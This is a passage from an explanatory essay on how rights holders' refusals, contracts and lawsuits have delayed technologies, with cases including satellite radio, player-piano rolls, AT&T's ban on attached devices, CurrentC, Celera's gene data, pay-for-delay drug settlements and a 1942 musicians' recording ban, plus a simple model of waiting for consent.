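The FCC asked for comments on repeater rules in March 1997 but did not settle them until May 2010, in *Amendment of Part 27 of the Commission's Rules* (2010). In the meantime the companies ran their repeaters under temporary permission, so listeners did not have to wait 13 years.

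The limit on local programming lasted and changed what the companies broadcast. In 1997 the FCC proposed that repeaters carry only what the satellites sent. XM and Sirius complied by broadcasting traffic and weather reports for large cities to every subscriber nationwide, which used up national channels on information most listeners did not need. The NAB asked the FCC to stop this as well, according to Radio World's *The NAB attacks satellite localism*, but the reports stayed on the air.

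When XM and Sirius agreed to merge in February 2007, the NAB opposed the merger too, calling it a "merger-to-monopoly" in its petition to the FCC (extract in NAB, 2007). Dozens of members of the House of Representatives also objected. The FCC approved the merger in July 2008, 17 months after the announcement.

The NAB's objection is in tension with its earlier case, because satellite radio was less likely to ruin local stations if it was a market of its own. Both claims could still be true, since satellite radio might take enough listeners to hurt a small station even if free local radio did little to hold down subscription prices.

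### The radio that stored songs

Record labels could not stop XM from playing their music, because satellite radio had a statutory licence like the one Pandora used. But they could object when XM let subscribers keep the songs. In spring 2006 XM introduced the Inno, a pocket receiver made by Pioneer that could store about 50 hours of broadcasts and sort them into individual songs. The songs could be played only while the owner subscribed to XM.

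The major labels sued XM in New York that May and asked for up to $150,000 for each song copied. They argued that XM was running a download service without paying for the downloads. Sirius had avoided a similar suit over its own recorder, the S50, by agreeing to pay the labels.

XM replied that the 1992 home recording law protected it. In January 2007 Judge Deborah Batts refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the law could protect a company that distributed recorders, but XM was also supplying the music to the people who recorded it.

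XM then settled with the four major labels one at a time between December 2007 and the middle of 2008, beginning with Universal. Music publishers had brought their own suit in 2007. XM kept selling the Inno during the labels' case, so the suit did not delay buyers. XM and the labels kept the settlement terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much XM paid to keep selling the Inno.

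## Whose consent is needed and what ends a restriction

How long a restriction lasts depends partly on how many owners have to agree and partly on what each would lose by agreeing. XM could sell its recording radio while it settled with the record labels one at a time, but Spotify waited for all four major labels before it launched in the United States.

### What a refusal is worth

A hypothetical record label expects a new streaming service to reduce its download income by $3 million a month. The service offers it $2 million a month in fees. Accepting would leave the label $1 million a month worse off, so it refuses. It would accept any offer above $3 million a month.

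The label would also change its mind if listeners had a substitute it could not control. Suppose listeners are moving to pirate sites, and the label will lose $2 million of the $3 million a month whatever it does. Refusing now protects only $1 million a month, so the old offer of $2 million is worth taking. Celera sold access to human gene sequences on restrictive terms, but it could no longer control access to a sequence once public researchers had published it. Similarly, a customer whom one AI supplier turns away can often buy from another.

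Even then, the label may hold out for a higher fee. Signing at $2 million a month would leave it $1 million a month better off than refusing, so waiting a year costs it $12 million. But if waiting raises the fee to $2.5 million a month for a five-year contract, the label gains $30 million over the contract. So a deal can take a long time even when both sides already prefer it to no deal.

### The arithmetic of consent

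The figures here are an illustration and do not describe any real industry. Suppose each holder takes *m* months on average to agree, decides independently of the others, and has the same chance of agreeing in every month that passes. With *n* holders, the first agreement comes after *m/n* months on average, because any of them could provide it. The next comes from the remaining *n* − 1 holders and takes another *m*/(*n* − 1) months. This continues until one holder is left, who takes *m* months alone. Adding up the steps gives:

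expected wait for all *n* holders = *m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

expected wait for any one holder = *m*/*n*

If four holders take an average of 12 months each to consent, the first consent arrives after 3 months on average, and the other three follow after a further 4, 6 and 12 months. A product that needs all four waits 25 months on average, and a product that needs consent from any one holder waits 3.

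| Number of holders, averaging 12 months each | Months until any one agrees | Months until all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 35 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 60 |

The wait for every holder to sign grows slowly with the number of holders. Going from 4 to 80 makes it only 2.4 times as long. With four holders, the wait is 25 months, and 12 of those are spent waiting for the last signature, so a company that can sell its product with three catalogues opens after 13 months. One very reluctant holder can add more delay than several ordinary ones. If three holders average 6 months and the fourth averages 36, the expected wait is about 38 months, longer than for ten holders who average 12.

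In practice, holders' decisions are linked, because they follow the same lawsuits and sales figures, belong to the same trade bodies, and often wait to see what the others do. If four holders each took 12 months on average to sign, independently of one another, the gap between the first and last signatures would average 22 months. Spotify's four labels signed within about six months of one another, which independent holders would do only about 6% of the time. The matching clause in Sony's contract helps to explain this bunching. If holders always moved together, the average wait would be 12 months whether there were 4 or 80.

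The wait can also grow because rights holders' decisions depend on one another. The last holder to sign knows that the launch depends on its signature alone, so it can ask for more than the others got. The chance of agreement also jumps when a court rules or a contract expires.

### Piano rolls: a fee instead of permission

A player piano plays itself from a roll of punched paper. American makers needed no permission to put a song on a roll, because a federal court in Massachusetts ruled in 1888 that a roll did not infringe the song's copyright. The Aeolian Company, a leading maker, paid songwriters anyway. In 1902 it signed contracts with many of the large music publishers for the right to make rolls of their songs. The contracts would take effect if a court found that such a right existed. Aeolian then paid for a lawsuit to establish the right, and had spent $50,000 on lawyers by the time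 it published a pamphlet defending the plan, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018).

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) reprints an earlier House committee's finding that Aeolian's contracts covered more than 80 publishers and ran for decades. If the lawsuit had succeeded, Aeolian's competitors would have needed its permission.

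White-Smith, a publisher, sued the maker of the Apollo player piano over rolls of "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe". In February 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Apollo. It held that a copy of a song had to be something a person could read as music, and that Congress could change the law.

Congress had already begun hearings in 1906. The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that makers of rolls and records used their work without paying. John O'Connell, who represented New York piano makers, replied that his clients did not object to paying as long as every manufacturer could use the music. After the ruling, songwriters, piano makers and record makers agreed on a fee that would apply to everyone, although the record makers thought 2 cents too much for cheap records. Some publishers opposed the bill and delayed it in 1908, but the president signed it on 4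 March 1909. It took effect that July, 16 months after the ruling.

The 1909 Act gave composers control over mechanical copies of new songs. An owner could refuse to allow the first recording or roll, but once they had allowed one, anyone could make another for 2 cents a copy. Songs copyrighted before July 1909 remained free to copy mechanically, so the Act gave Aeolian no rights over the existing repertoire.

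Aeolian's plan lasted seven years but never took effect, so buyers of player pianos faced no delay. The rolls did not change either, but makers paid about 5% of their selling price for something that had been free. White-Smith's treasurer said that opponents had greatly exaggerated the danger of a monopoly, and Aeolian pointed out in a pamphlet that the contracts left out some popular songs and all sound recordings. Still, Mostly IP History notes that the pamphlet left the impression that Aeolian would have dominated the market for player pianos.

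Congress could act quickly because it was creating a new right. O'Connell and the chairman of the American Bar Association's copyright committee both argued that lawmakers could attach conditions to a new right because doing so took nothing from anyone. Replacing an existing right to refuse permission with a right to collect a fee is harder, because the owners lose the power to refuse.

### AT&T's ban on attached devices

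AT&T and its Bell companies ran most of the American telephone system, so a company that wanted to sell an attachment had to persuade only AT&T. AT&T's tariffs, the charges and conditions it filed with the FCC, banned any attachment "not furnished by the telephone company". Customers who broke the rule could lose their telephone line.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto the telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the caller. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. AT&T told sellers and customers that its tariff banned the device, and some distributors stopped stocking it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC heard final arguments in November 1951 and dismissed the complaint four years later, mainly because callers who used the cup for privacy sounded quieter and less clear to the person at the other end.

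An appeals court reversed that decision in November 1956, almost eight years after the complaint. Judge Bazelon (1956) noted in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* that callers could get the same effect by cupping a hand round the mouthpiece, and that nobody outside the conversation would notice. He also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while competitors had to wait for the FCC's approval.

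The FCC ordered AT&T in February 1957 to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T's rewritten tariff still banned devices that connected the telephone network to other equipment, but the FCC let it take effect. Two years later, Thomas Carter of Dallas began selling the Carterfone, a cradle for a telephone handset that linked the caller to someone on a two-way mobile radio. The telephone companies warned customers not to use it. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966, some of them abroad.

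Carter sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole network and so had to control every part, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. On 26 June 1968 the FCC struck down the ban. Johnson (1968), in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, explained that the tariff had been unlawful from the start because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still exclude harmful equipment and set technical standards for the rest. Johnson also stressed that the tariff was AT&T's own rule, which the FCC had merely allowed.

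An FCC document described the Carterfone decision as the end of an 11-year struggle, or "so we thought at the time". AT&T replaced the ban with a requirement, effective 1 January 1969 according to History of Computer Communications, that customers connect their own equipment through a protective device from the telephone company. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* reports that there were nearly 100 kinds of these connectors by 1974, and 1.16 million in use by July 1978. When the FCC considered complaints about the new tariff, it noted that the telephone company also had to supply the dial.

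State regulators sided with AT&T. They feared that local bills would rise if it lost equipment revenue, and in 1973 they published a study of 1,523 faults as evidence that customers' own equipment had harmed the service. The FCC reviewed the data five weeks later and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. In October 1975 the FCC allowed people to plug in equipment directly, without a connector, if it met technical standards. The states and other opponents appealed and lost in March 1977. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) uses 17 October 1977 as the cut-off date for equipment that people had already connected under the old rules.

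AT&T's ban on outside equipment lasted 19 and a half years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint, and direct connection took another nine. Both devices stayed on sale throughout, so the gross gap is zero. The harm was lost sales, which are hard to estimate. The connector rule allowed outside equipment only if it was altered to include a part from AT&T.

### CurrentC: a coalition that fell apart

In August 2012 a group of large American retailers, including Walmart, Best Buy, CVS and Rite Aid, launched the Merchant Customer Exchange to build a phone payment system called CurrentC. It would take money directly from shoppers' bank accounts, so shops would avoid the fee on each card payment (The Christian Science Monitor, *Apple Pay*). Members agreed not to accept rival systems. They signed well before anyone knew whether Apple Pay would exist, according to Engadget's *A group of retailers can't support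 Apple Pay* (2014).

When Apple Pay launched in October 2014, it worked at CVS tills even though CVS had not joined the launch. About a week later, CVS and Rite Aid switched off their wireless readers, which also blocked Google Wallet and Softcard. In *Why CVS and Rite Aid are blocking Apple Pay*, Elmer-DeWitt (2014) described buying toothpaste at Walgreens instead of at a closer CVS because Walgreens was part of Apple's launch. A chain could keep Apple Pay off its own tills, but it risked losing customers to a competitor.

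Each member of the group bore that risk alone, while any benefit from CurrentC would go to all of them. The group's size also worked against it, because it needed every member to keep refusing and would start to break when any one gave in. If each of the group's 70 members took 36 months on average to give in, independently of the others, the first would do so after about two weeks. The exclusive contract was meant to keep members from giving in.

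The contract did not hold every retailer for the full three years. In April 2015 Best Buy announced that it would accept Apple Pay in its app, and in its shops later that year. The chief executive of the retailers' group behind CurrentC left soon afterwards. CurrentC was still unfinished. MacRumors' *Apple Pay Rival CurrentC Launching in Limited Trial Next Month* (2015) reported that it would work with a shop's own card or a user's bank account details, but not with an ordinary Visa debit card.

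The group tested the system in Columbus, Ohio, for eight months and then postponed the national launch, according to Digital Transactions' *After Eight Months of Testing, MCX Postpones CurrentC Rollout*. It also laid off 30 people, about 40% of its staff (Fortune, 2016). The trial's last day was 28 June 2016 (NFCW, *MCX to end CurrentC pilot and disable all accounts*, 2016). The trial ended less than four years after the coalition formed and 20 months after its members began blocking Apple Pay, and Apple had not had to change its product.

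### When the contract runs out

Rite Aid waited for the contract to end, then turned on Apple Pay and Google Wallet in its 4,600 shops on 15 August 2015, three years after the group's launch (MacRumors, *Rite Aid Reverses Course, Will Accept Apple Pay Starting August 15*, 2015). The group had said publicly that its members worked with it "exclusively" (FinTech Futures, *Rite Aid Reconnects NFC at its Stores Nationwide, Welcoming All NFC Payments*, 2015). The same tills had provided the same service before Rite Aid switched off their readers, so the expected lag is zero and the net delay is a little under ten months.

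When an exclusive contract ends, a company is free to accept the technology it blocked but doesn't have to. Walmart kept refusing Apple Pay for another 11 years after its CurrentC contract ended, while promoting its own payment app. Scribner (2026), in *Walmart finally adding Apple Pay, other tap-to-pay options*, reported the change of policy in August 2026. Some shops would start on 24 August, all of Walmart's American shops by the end of the year and its petrol stations by mid-2027 (MacRumors, *Walmart to Begin Accepting Apple Pay in U.S. Stores*, 2026). The contract can explain only about the first ten months of the nearly 12-year wait. The rest was Walmart's own choice, which it has not fully reversed. In November 2026 the software developer Tsai passed on a report that Walmart had removed Apple Pay from its app and website within weeks of adding it, though its shops still accepted it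 (*Walmart to Support Apple Pay*, 2026).

A payment can also end a restriction early. Music publishers, for example, dropped their suit over DAT recorders in return for a royalty. The product did change in that case, because the settlement kept the limit on copying.

### What makes a restriction last

AT&T's ban outlasted CurrentC's by decades mainly because callers had no other telephone network to join, whereas shoppers could go to another chemist. Substitutes seem to matter more than the number of holders whose consent is needed, since AT&T alone held out longer than 70 retailers did. Having many holders is a serious obstacle for a product that needs all of them, as on-demand streaming does, but a weak one for a product that can start with one.

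A holder also benefits from being able to write the next version of the rule. AT&T lost in 1956 and 1968, and each time it drafted the replacement. The 1909 Act left publishers little to redraft because it fixed the fee and let every manufacturer use the licence. A regulator that strikes out a term without specifying its replacement may have to return to the subject several times.

Holders also refuse consent for longer when refusing costs them nothing while the case is pending. AT&T kept its equipment business during the four years the FCC left the Hush-A-Phone case undecided, and the 1968 Carterfone decision awarded no damages because nobody had asked for any. The threat of a large award came much later, when Litton, which sold competing equipment, won jury awards of more than $90 million against AT&T in an antitrust case. That figure is before the tripling that antitrust law allows, according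 to Judge Oakes's 1983 appeal opinion.

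## Studies that measure the delay

The estimates of net delay for DAT recorders, Spotify and satellite radio all depend on a guess about when the product would have arrived without the restriction. Economists can replace the guess with a comparison when a restriction covers some items but not similar ones, or ends sooner for some than for others. They have done this for human genes, laboratory mice, generic drugs and online storage companies.

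### Celera's two-year hold on human genes

Sequencing a gene means working out the order of the chemical units in its DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to sequence every human gene by 2005. In May 1998 a new company called Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out to do it in three years. The public project then brought its target forward to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and the public project continued until April 2003.

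Laboratories in the public project had to post each sequence online within 24 hours, for anyone to use. People could view Celera's sequences on a website or order a free DVD, but only after agreeing to a contract that barred them from redistributing the data or using them commercially. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. Celera also sold access to its database. Universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year.

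Celera's terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had sequenced it. The project expected to reach all of them by 2003, so everyone knew roughly when the restriction would end. Amgen, Novartis and other drug companies subscribed anyway. "They didn't want to wait for it," Venter said. Because the companies were paying mainly to have the data up to two years early, their fees are a rare market price for a delay.

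In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams (2010) studied 27,882 genes, of which Celera had held 1,682, or 6%, under its contract. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a trait or disease. She also recorded whether scientists had found any such link, and whether a laboratory was selling a diagnostic test based on the gene in 2009.

She began by comparing Celera's genes with 2,851 others that scientists had sequenced in the same year, 2001.

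| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Any known link to a trait, however tentative | 40% | 56% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| In use in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests. But this comparison is unfair to Celera because the public project had gone early for genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were probably less interesting. Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers published on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. The gap in papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, which is 15% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests fell to 23% of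 the average. Williams sums up the adjusted results as a reduction of 20 to 30%, although the individual measures range from 12% to 35%.

Williams's next test followed each gene from 2001 to 2009, comparing it before and after its release. A gene's medical importance does not change when a contract ends, so this removes most of the unfairness from the comparison. While Celera held a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year about it, a drop of about 45% of the average. They were also 8.3 percentage points less likely to know of any link between the gene and a trait. Publication rose in the first year after release and stayed higher. Williams found no sign of the burst and fall that would have occurred if scientists had been holding back finished papers until the data were free.

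Her last test used only Celera's own genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict its release year, so the two groups seem to have been similar at the start. Publications on the 2002 group increased that year and those on the 2003 group increased a year later, after which scientists published at similar rates on both. But the share of genes with a known link to a trait remained lower in the 2003 group through 2009, the last year of the data.

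Research on the 2003 group returned to normal speed but never went faster, so it did not catch up with the 2002 group. Williams compared the 2002 group in each year with the 2003 group one year later and found no statistically significant difference in any year. These results are consistent with an extra year under Celera's contract leaving knowledge about a gene permanently one year behind.

The data do not prove that rule. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only in 2007 and 2008, and in the other years it could have been due to chance. The groups were small, though, so the test could have missed a modest difference in those years.

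Williams suggests several reasons why companies with profitable ideas for tests did not always buy licences, which in theory would have prevented any delay. To negotiate, a company had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own tests and might copy it. Celera could not tell what a test would cost to develop, so it might ask for too much. Some academics were unsure what the contract allowed, and one told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Celera had also applied for patents on many of the genes. Most of the applications failed, but researchers could not know in 2001 that they would, so fear of patents may explain some of the effect.

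Williams measured the harm against a world in which Celera's genes had been free from the start. Without Celera, scientists might have had to wait longer for the sequences. After Celera appeared, the public project brought its completion date forward by two years, and many observers credited Celera. If they were right, the company may have advanced research overall even though its contract held back research on particular genes. Williams suggests that a government could have kept the benefit and avoided the harm by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

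She also cautions that some scientists may have switched from Celera's genes to free ones instead of doing less research. Each switch takes a paper from one group and adds it to the other, so the gap between the groups would overstate the total loss of research.

### DuPont's terms for engineered mice

Unlike Celera's contract, which had a known end date, DuPont's restrictions on laboratory mice lasted until a government agency negotiated their removal. DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. The "onco" method inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or another disease, and "Cre-lox" switches off a gene in a chosen tissue. In the 1990s, universities had to sign DuPont's licence to use either kind of mouse legally. The licence required yearly reports on the research, limited how colleagues could share mice and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any resulting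 product. Few universities signed. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mouse, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on onco mice a year later. Academics no longer had to give DuPont any claim on their later discoveries. They could order the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, using a simple standard form.

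Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. Researchers who use a new type of mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so the economists tracked citations to the papers on 2,171 types of mice. The agreements covered 130 of these types. Most of the rest were "knock-out" mice, which scientists make by deleting a gene. The University of Utah held a patent on that method but never enforced it, so access to knock-out mice did not change.

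Citations to the DuPont mice rose by 30% compared with the others, once researchers had had about two years to publish. The increase was 22% in the first three years after that and 43% later. It was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%) than for onco mice (27%), which is consistent with how the mice had been supplied. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying onco mice in defiance of DuPont since the early 1990s, but no open supplier had offered Cre-lox mice. However, the Cre-lox figure is based on only 28 mice.

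Most of the new work came from senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while citations by senior scientists who had already cited the mouse rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. DuPont's terms had probably mattered less to a laboratory that already worked with a mouse than to one that wanted to try an unproven idea.

The usual defence of such terms is that inventors would create less without them. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) reports that the final version of the research found no fall in the creation of new Cre-lox or onco mice after the agreements. This is good evidence about academics, who have other reasons to invent, but it does not show that DuPont would have developed Cre-lox without the prospect of a patent. The agreements also improved the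 supply of mice while relaxing the legal terms, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

### Drug companies that pay rivals to wait

Papers and citations show how much research a restriction prevented, but drug patent settlements set a date when a competitor may start selling. Under a 1984 American law, a generic drug maker can challenge the patents on a brand-name drug before they expire. The brand company usually sues, and many of these suits end with the two companies agreeing on a launch date for the generic. In some settlements the brand company also pays the challenger to accept a later date. Both can profit because a monopoly earns more than two competitors would together.

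The first challenger can also delay all the others. The law rewards it with 180 days as the only generic on the market, and later challengers typically have to wait until that period ends. If the first challenger agrees not to launch for three years, the others have to wait too.

Drug companies have to send patent settlements between brand-name and generic makers to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) covered 218 final settlements from January 2004 to September 2009. In 66 of them, the generic maker received some compensation and agreed to delay its launch. The other 152 did not combine compensation with a delay. Staff measured the time from the signing of each settlement to the generic's launch date, giving more weight to drugs with higher sales. The wait averaged nearly 17 months longer in settlements with a payment than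 in those without one. The probability of such a large gap arising by chance was below 1%.

The 17 months is already a net delay, because it is measured against the lag in settlements without payment. The staff estimated that this delay cost drug buyers $3.5 billion a year. They multiplied $3.2 billion of affected annual sales by a 77% saving from generics and by 1.42 years. With other reasonable assumptions, including delays from half a year to two and a half years, the cost ranged from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion. *The Price Tag of "Pay-for-Delay"* (Feldman 2022) gives a much higher estimate of $6.2 billion to $37.1 billion a year between 2006 and 2017. Those figures use list prices, which are often higher than what insurers pay after discounts.

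The two groups of drugs in the FTC's comparison may differ in ways other than payment, because companies choose when to pay. A brand company has most to gain by paying when its drug sells well or its patent is weak. The FTC staff also did not adjust for how long each patent had left to run, and a settlement over a patent with ten years left will tend to set a later launch date than one over a patent with three.

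Helland and Seabury (2016), in *Are Settlements in Patent Litigation Collusive?*, tried to separate the effect of settling from the kind of drug involved. American appeals courts once disagreed about whether such settlements were legal, so a company's freedom to settle depended partly on where it had its headquarters. Helland and Seabury used this variation, together with a measure of patent strength, to correct their estimates. Settlements seemed to go with more generic competition before the correction, but after it they cancelled out, for up to five years, the whole gain in competition that a patent challenge would otherwise bring. The study covered settlements of every kind, including those without a payment, so it supports the FTC's general conclusion but cannot confirm the 17 months.

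A ban on settlements would reduce brand companies' earnings, so Helland and Seabury also estimated its effect on research. They put the loss at under one new drug in 25 years, or 28 if they assumed a stronger link between profits and research spending. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends heavily on which estimate is right.

#### The industry's reply

Generic drug makers defend settlements too. Their trade body, the Association for Accessible Medicines, commissioned the IQVIA Institute's *Assessment of the Impact of Settlements* (2025), which identified 84 drugs whose first generic launched after 2013 under a settlement. It found that these generics launched on average 64 months before the patents expired. One of the drugs was Aubagio, a pill for multiple sclerosis. Its maker, Sanofi, settled with 20 generic companies in 2017, and their versions went on sale in March 2023, more than 11 years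 before the last patent was due to expire.

The two results are consistent because they are measured from different dates. Suppose a patent expires in January 2035. A settlement without payment lets the generic enter the market from January 2029, and one with payment lets it enter from June 2030. The payment delays the generic by 17 months, but the generic still arrives 55 months before the patent expires.

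The patent's expiry is a poor guess at when the generic would otherwise have launched. Using it means assuming that the brand company would have won every case, but generic makers won 73% of the cases that courts decided between 1992 and mid-2002, according to the FTC. The analysts also used the latest expiry date among a drug's patents, which makes the estimated gain from settling as large as possible. Before the analysis came out, the American patent office had found that expiry dates may not predict when competing products launch, as the law firm Foley (2024) noted.

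The industry has better arguments for settling. A generic maker that keeps litigating and loses may have to wait until the patents expire, and appeals take years. The lawyer Kurt Karst also argues in *New Report on Patent Litigation Settlements Says that they are Critically Necessary* (Karst 2025) that generic makers would challenge fewer patents if they could not settle. But neither argument explains why the brand company needs to pay, and 70% of the settlements in the FTC's sample did not combine payment with delay.

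#### The 2013 ruling

The number of paid settlements has followed the law closely. There were none in the year to September 2004, after an appeals court declared them illegal. Other appeals courts began to allow them in 2005, and the yearly total rose to 14 in 2006 and 19 in 2009. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that the FTC can challenge such settlements under competition law, but that they are not automatically illegal.

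In the year to September 2016, companies reported 232 settlements, 30 of which combined compensation with delay. In 29 of the 30, the brand company only covered legal costs, according to BioPharma Dive. In the other, the brand company promised not to sell its own unbranded version during the generic's first months. Another 14 settlements contained terms that might amount to compensation, but the FTC did not rule on these. The generic makers' association concluded that paid settlements were "no longer a systemic problem" and that Congress did not need to act.

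Cash payments have become rare, but the dispute now concerns less obvious kinds of payment. In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, in *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026), refused to dismiss claims over settlements involving the cancer drug Revlimid. Hospitals and insurers say the terms were meant to keep its price high. A bill in Congress, S. 1096, would make a settlement presumptively illegal if the generic maker received anything of value and agreed to hold back its product. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *Myths vs. Facts* (2026), a paper opposing the bill, uses the example of Aubagio to argue that the bill would push companies into longer lawsuits and make drug research harder to fund.

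### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

Michael Carrier's interviewees blamed the Napster injunction for a collapse in investment, but he had no comparison group to test this. A later copyright case provided one. In 2006 the cable television company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's computers instead of in a box at home. Film and television companies sued and won the first round in March 2007. In August 2008 an appeals court in New York reversed the decision, which favoured any company that stores files for its customers.

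In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) measured the share of venture capital investment in information technology that went to cloud computing, which provides storage and software over the internet. Venture capital is money that specialist investors put into young companies. After the Cablevision ruling, this share rose by 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in the European Union, where the ruling did not apply. Lerner and Rafert estimated that the ruling, together with opposite rulings in France and Germany, led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years.

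Several checks suggest that the ruling caused the rise in investment. Shares in 25 cloud companies rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected in the two days around the appeal decision. Investment rose for companies that store customers' files, which the ruling protected most directly, but not significantly for those that mainly rent out software. Investment also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding. Internet companies in general saw no similar increase.

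The dollar figures are much less certain. American investment in the cloud companies averaged $131 million a quarter before the ruling and $185 million after it. The increase totals about $540 million over the ten quarters, less than even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. The estimates therefore imply that investment would have fallen without the ruling, which is plausible during a financial crisis, but nobody can check it. The European investment used for comparison was only $7 million to $9 million a quarter, so one or two large deals could have changed the result.

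The French and German evidence is weaker still. Lerner and Rafert report that investment there fell relative to the rest of the European Union after courts ruled against online video recorders. But French cloud companies received no venture money in the three years before the ruling and a little afterwards. German ones received none in the two and a half years on either side of the first ruling. The relative fall therefore came entirely from growth in other countries.

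The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, helped pay for the research. Its members gain when courts limit what copyright owners can block, so the finding suits them, although the researchers published enough detail for readers to see the problems with the dollar estimates. The legal advantage did not last. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers and had designed its service around the Cablevision decision.

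### Why the results have no common average

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Genes under Celera's contract and free genes | Papers, known links to traits, diagnostic tests | 20 to 30% lower under the contract |
| Williams | Celera genes released in 2002 and in 2003 | Known links to traits | About one year behind for each extra year |
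| Murray and colleagues | DuPont's mice and other mice | Citations | 30% higher after the terms ended |
| FTC | Drug settlements with and without payment | Time until the generic's launch | Nearly 17 months longer with payment |
| Lerner and Rafert | American and European cloud companies | Venture investment | $728 million to $1.3 billion higher after the ruling |

Delays measured in months, papers and dollars cannot be averaged together, and even the percentages are not directly comparable. Williams's figure is a shortfall while a restriction lasted, and the figure for mice is a rise after one ended. If citations rose from 100 to 130, the restriction had been holding them 23% below the later level. Expressed as a shortfall, the effect for mice falls within Williams's range, which is some reassurance that restrictions on research material have effects of roughly this size.

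A shortfall in research can't be used to estimate a delay without knowing whether the missing work was done later. A quarter fewer papers might mean that scientists did the same work more slowly, or that some of it was never done. Only Williams's comparison of the 2002 and 2003 genes addresses this. Extra investment is an even less direct measure of delay, because the money can go to companies that fail.

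The two results expressed as lengths of time, one year for Celera and 17 months for drugs, come from restrictions with a known end date. Researchers could plan for Celera's restrictions to end in 2003, and a generic maker knows its launch date from the day it signs the agreement. Spotify and the makers of DAT recorders had no such date to plan around, and neither result measures the effect of that uncertainty.

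## Union agreements that limit a technology

Like Celera's customers and generic drug makers, employers who sign a collective agreement know in advance when their restrictions will end. A collective agreement is a contract in which a trade union and a group of employers settle pay and working conditions for a fixed term. Employers need union members' labour, and some unions have used that need to make them limit a technology.

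### How the limit works and where it leaks

A collective agreement binds only the employers who have signed it or belong to an association that has. The dockworkers' agreement on the American East and Gulf Coasts covers the shipping lines and terminal operators in the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), and any company that signs up later, according to USMX's *Master Contract*. During an agreement, the union normally promises not to strike, and disputes go to an arbitrator, a private judge accepted by both sides. The union can threaten to strike again when the agreement ends.

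Employers who have not signed the agreement can use the technology freely, and those who have may be able to move work to them or sell them the equipment. Unions try to write contracts that close these gaps. For example, USMX's members may sell the trailers that carry containers only to buyers who promise that union members will keep repairing them until September 2030.

Employers can also pay a union to accept a technology. Since 1960, shipping lines have paid dockworkers a royalty on container cargo to make up for the work lost to containers (Labor Notes, *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*). Containers spread anyway, and the dockworkers received a share of the savings.

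### The musicians' recording ban, 1942 to 1944

The American Federation of Musicians had no agreement with the record companies to limit recording, so it began by withholding its members' work. In late June 1942 its president, James Petrillo, told the companies that members would make no more records after the end of July. Members could still play live on the radio and at concerts, and record for the armed forces.

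Petrillo complained that in no other trade did "the workman create the machine which destroys him", as quoted in *The Silence Was Deafening* by the union lawyer Harvey Mars (2016). His main target was radio. Music filled nearly three-quarters of airtime, and less than half of that music was live, according to Leiter's *Musicians and Petrillo*. But a court had ruled in 1940 that musicians' rights in a record ended once it was sold, so the union could not stop stations from playing records and could only stop its members from making new ones.

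Radio stations bought about 1% of all records, so the union's recording ban was an indirect way to reach them. However, two of the three largest record companies, Columbia and RCA Victor, had the same owners as the radio networks CBS and NBC. In January 1943 the union's president, James Petrillo, conceded to a Senate committee that many small stations could not be expected to employ musicians. He also admitted that he had not fully considered how the ban would affect private and educational users, according to *NAB reports* (1943). Its publisher, the National Association of Broadcasters, was his loudest opponent.

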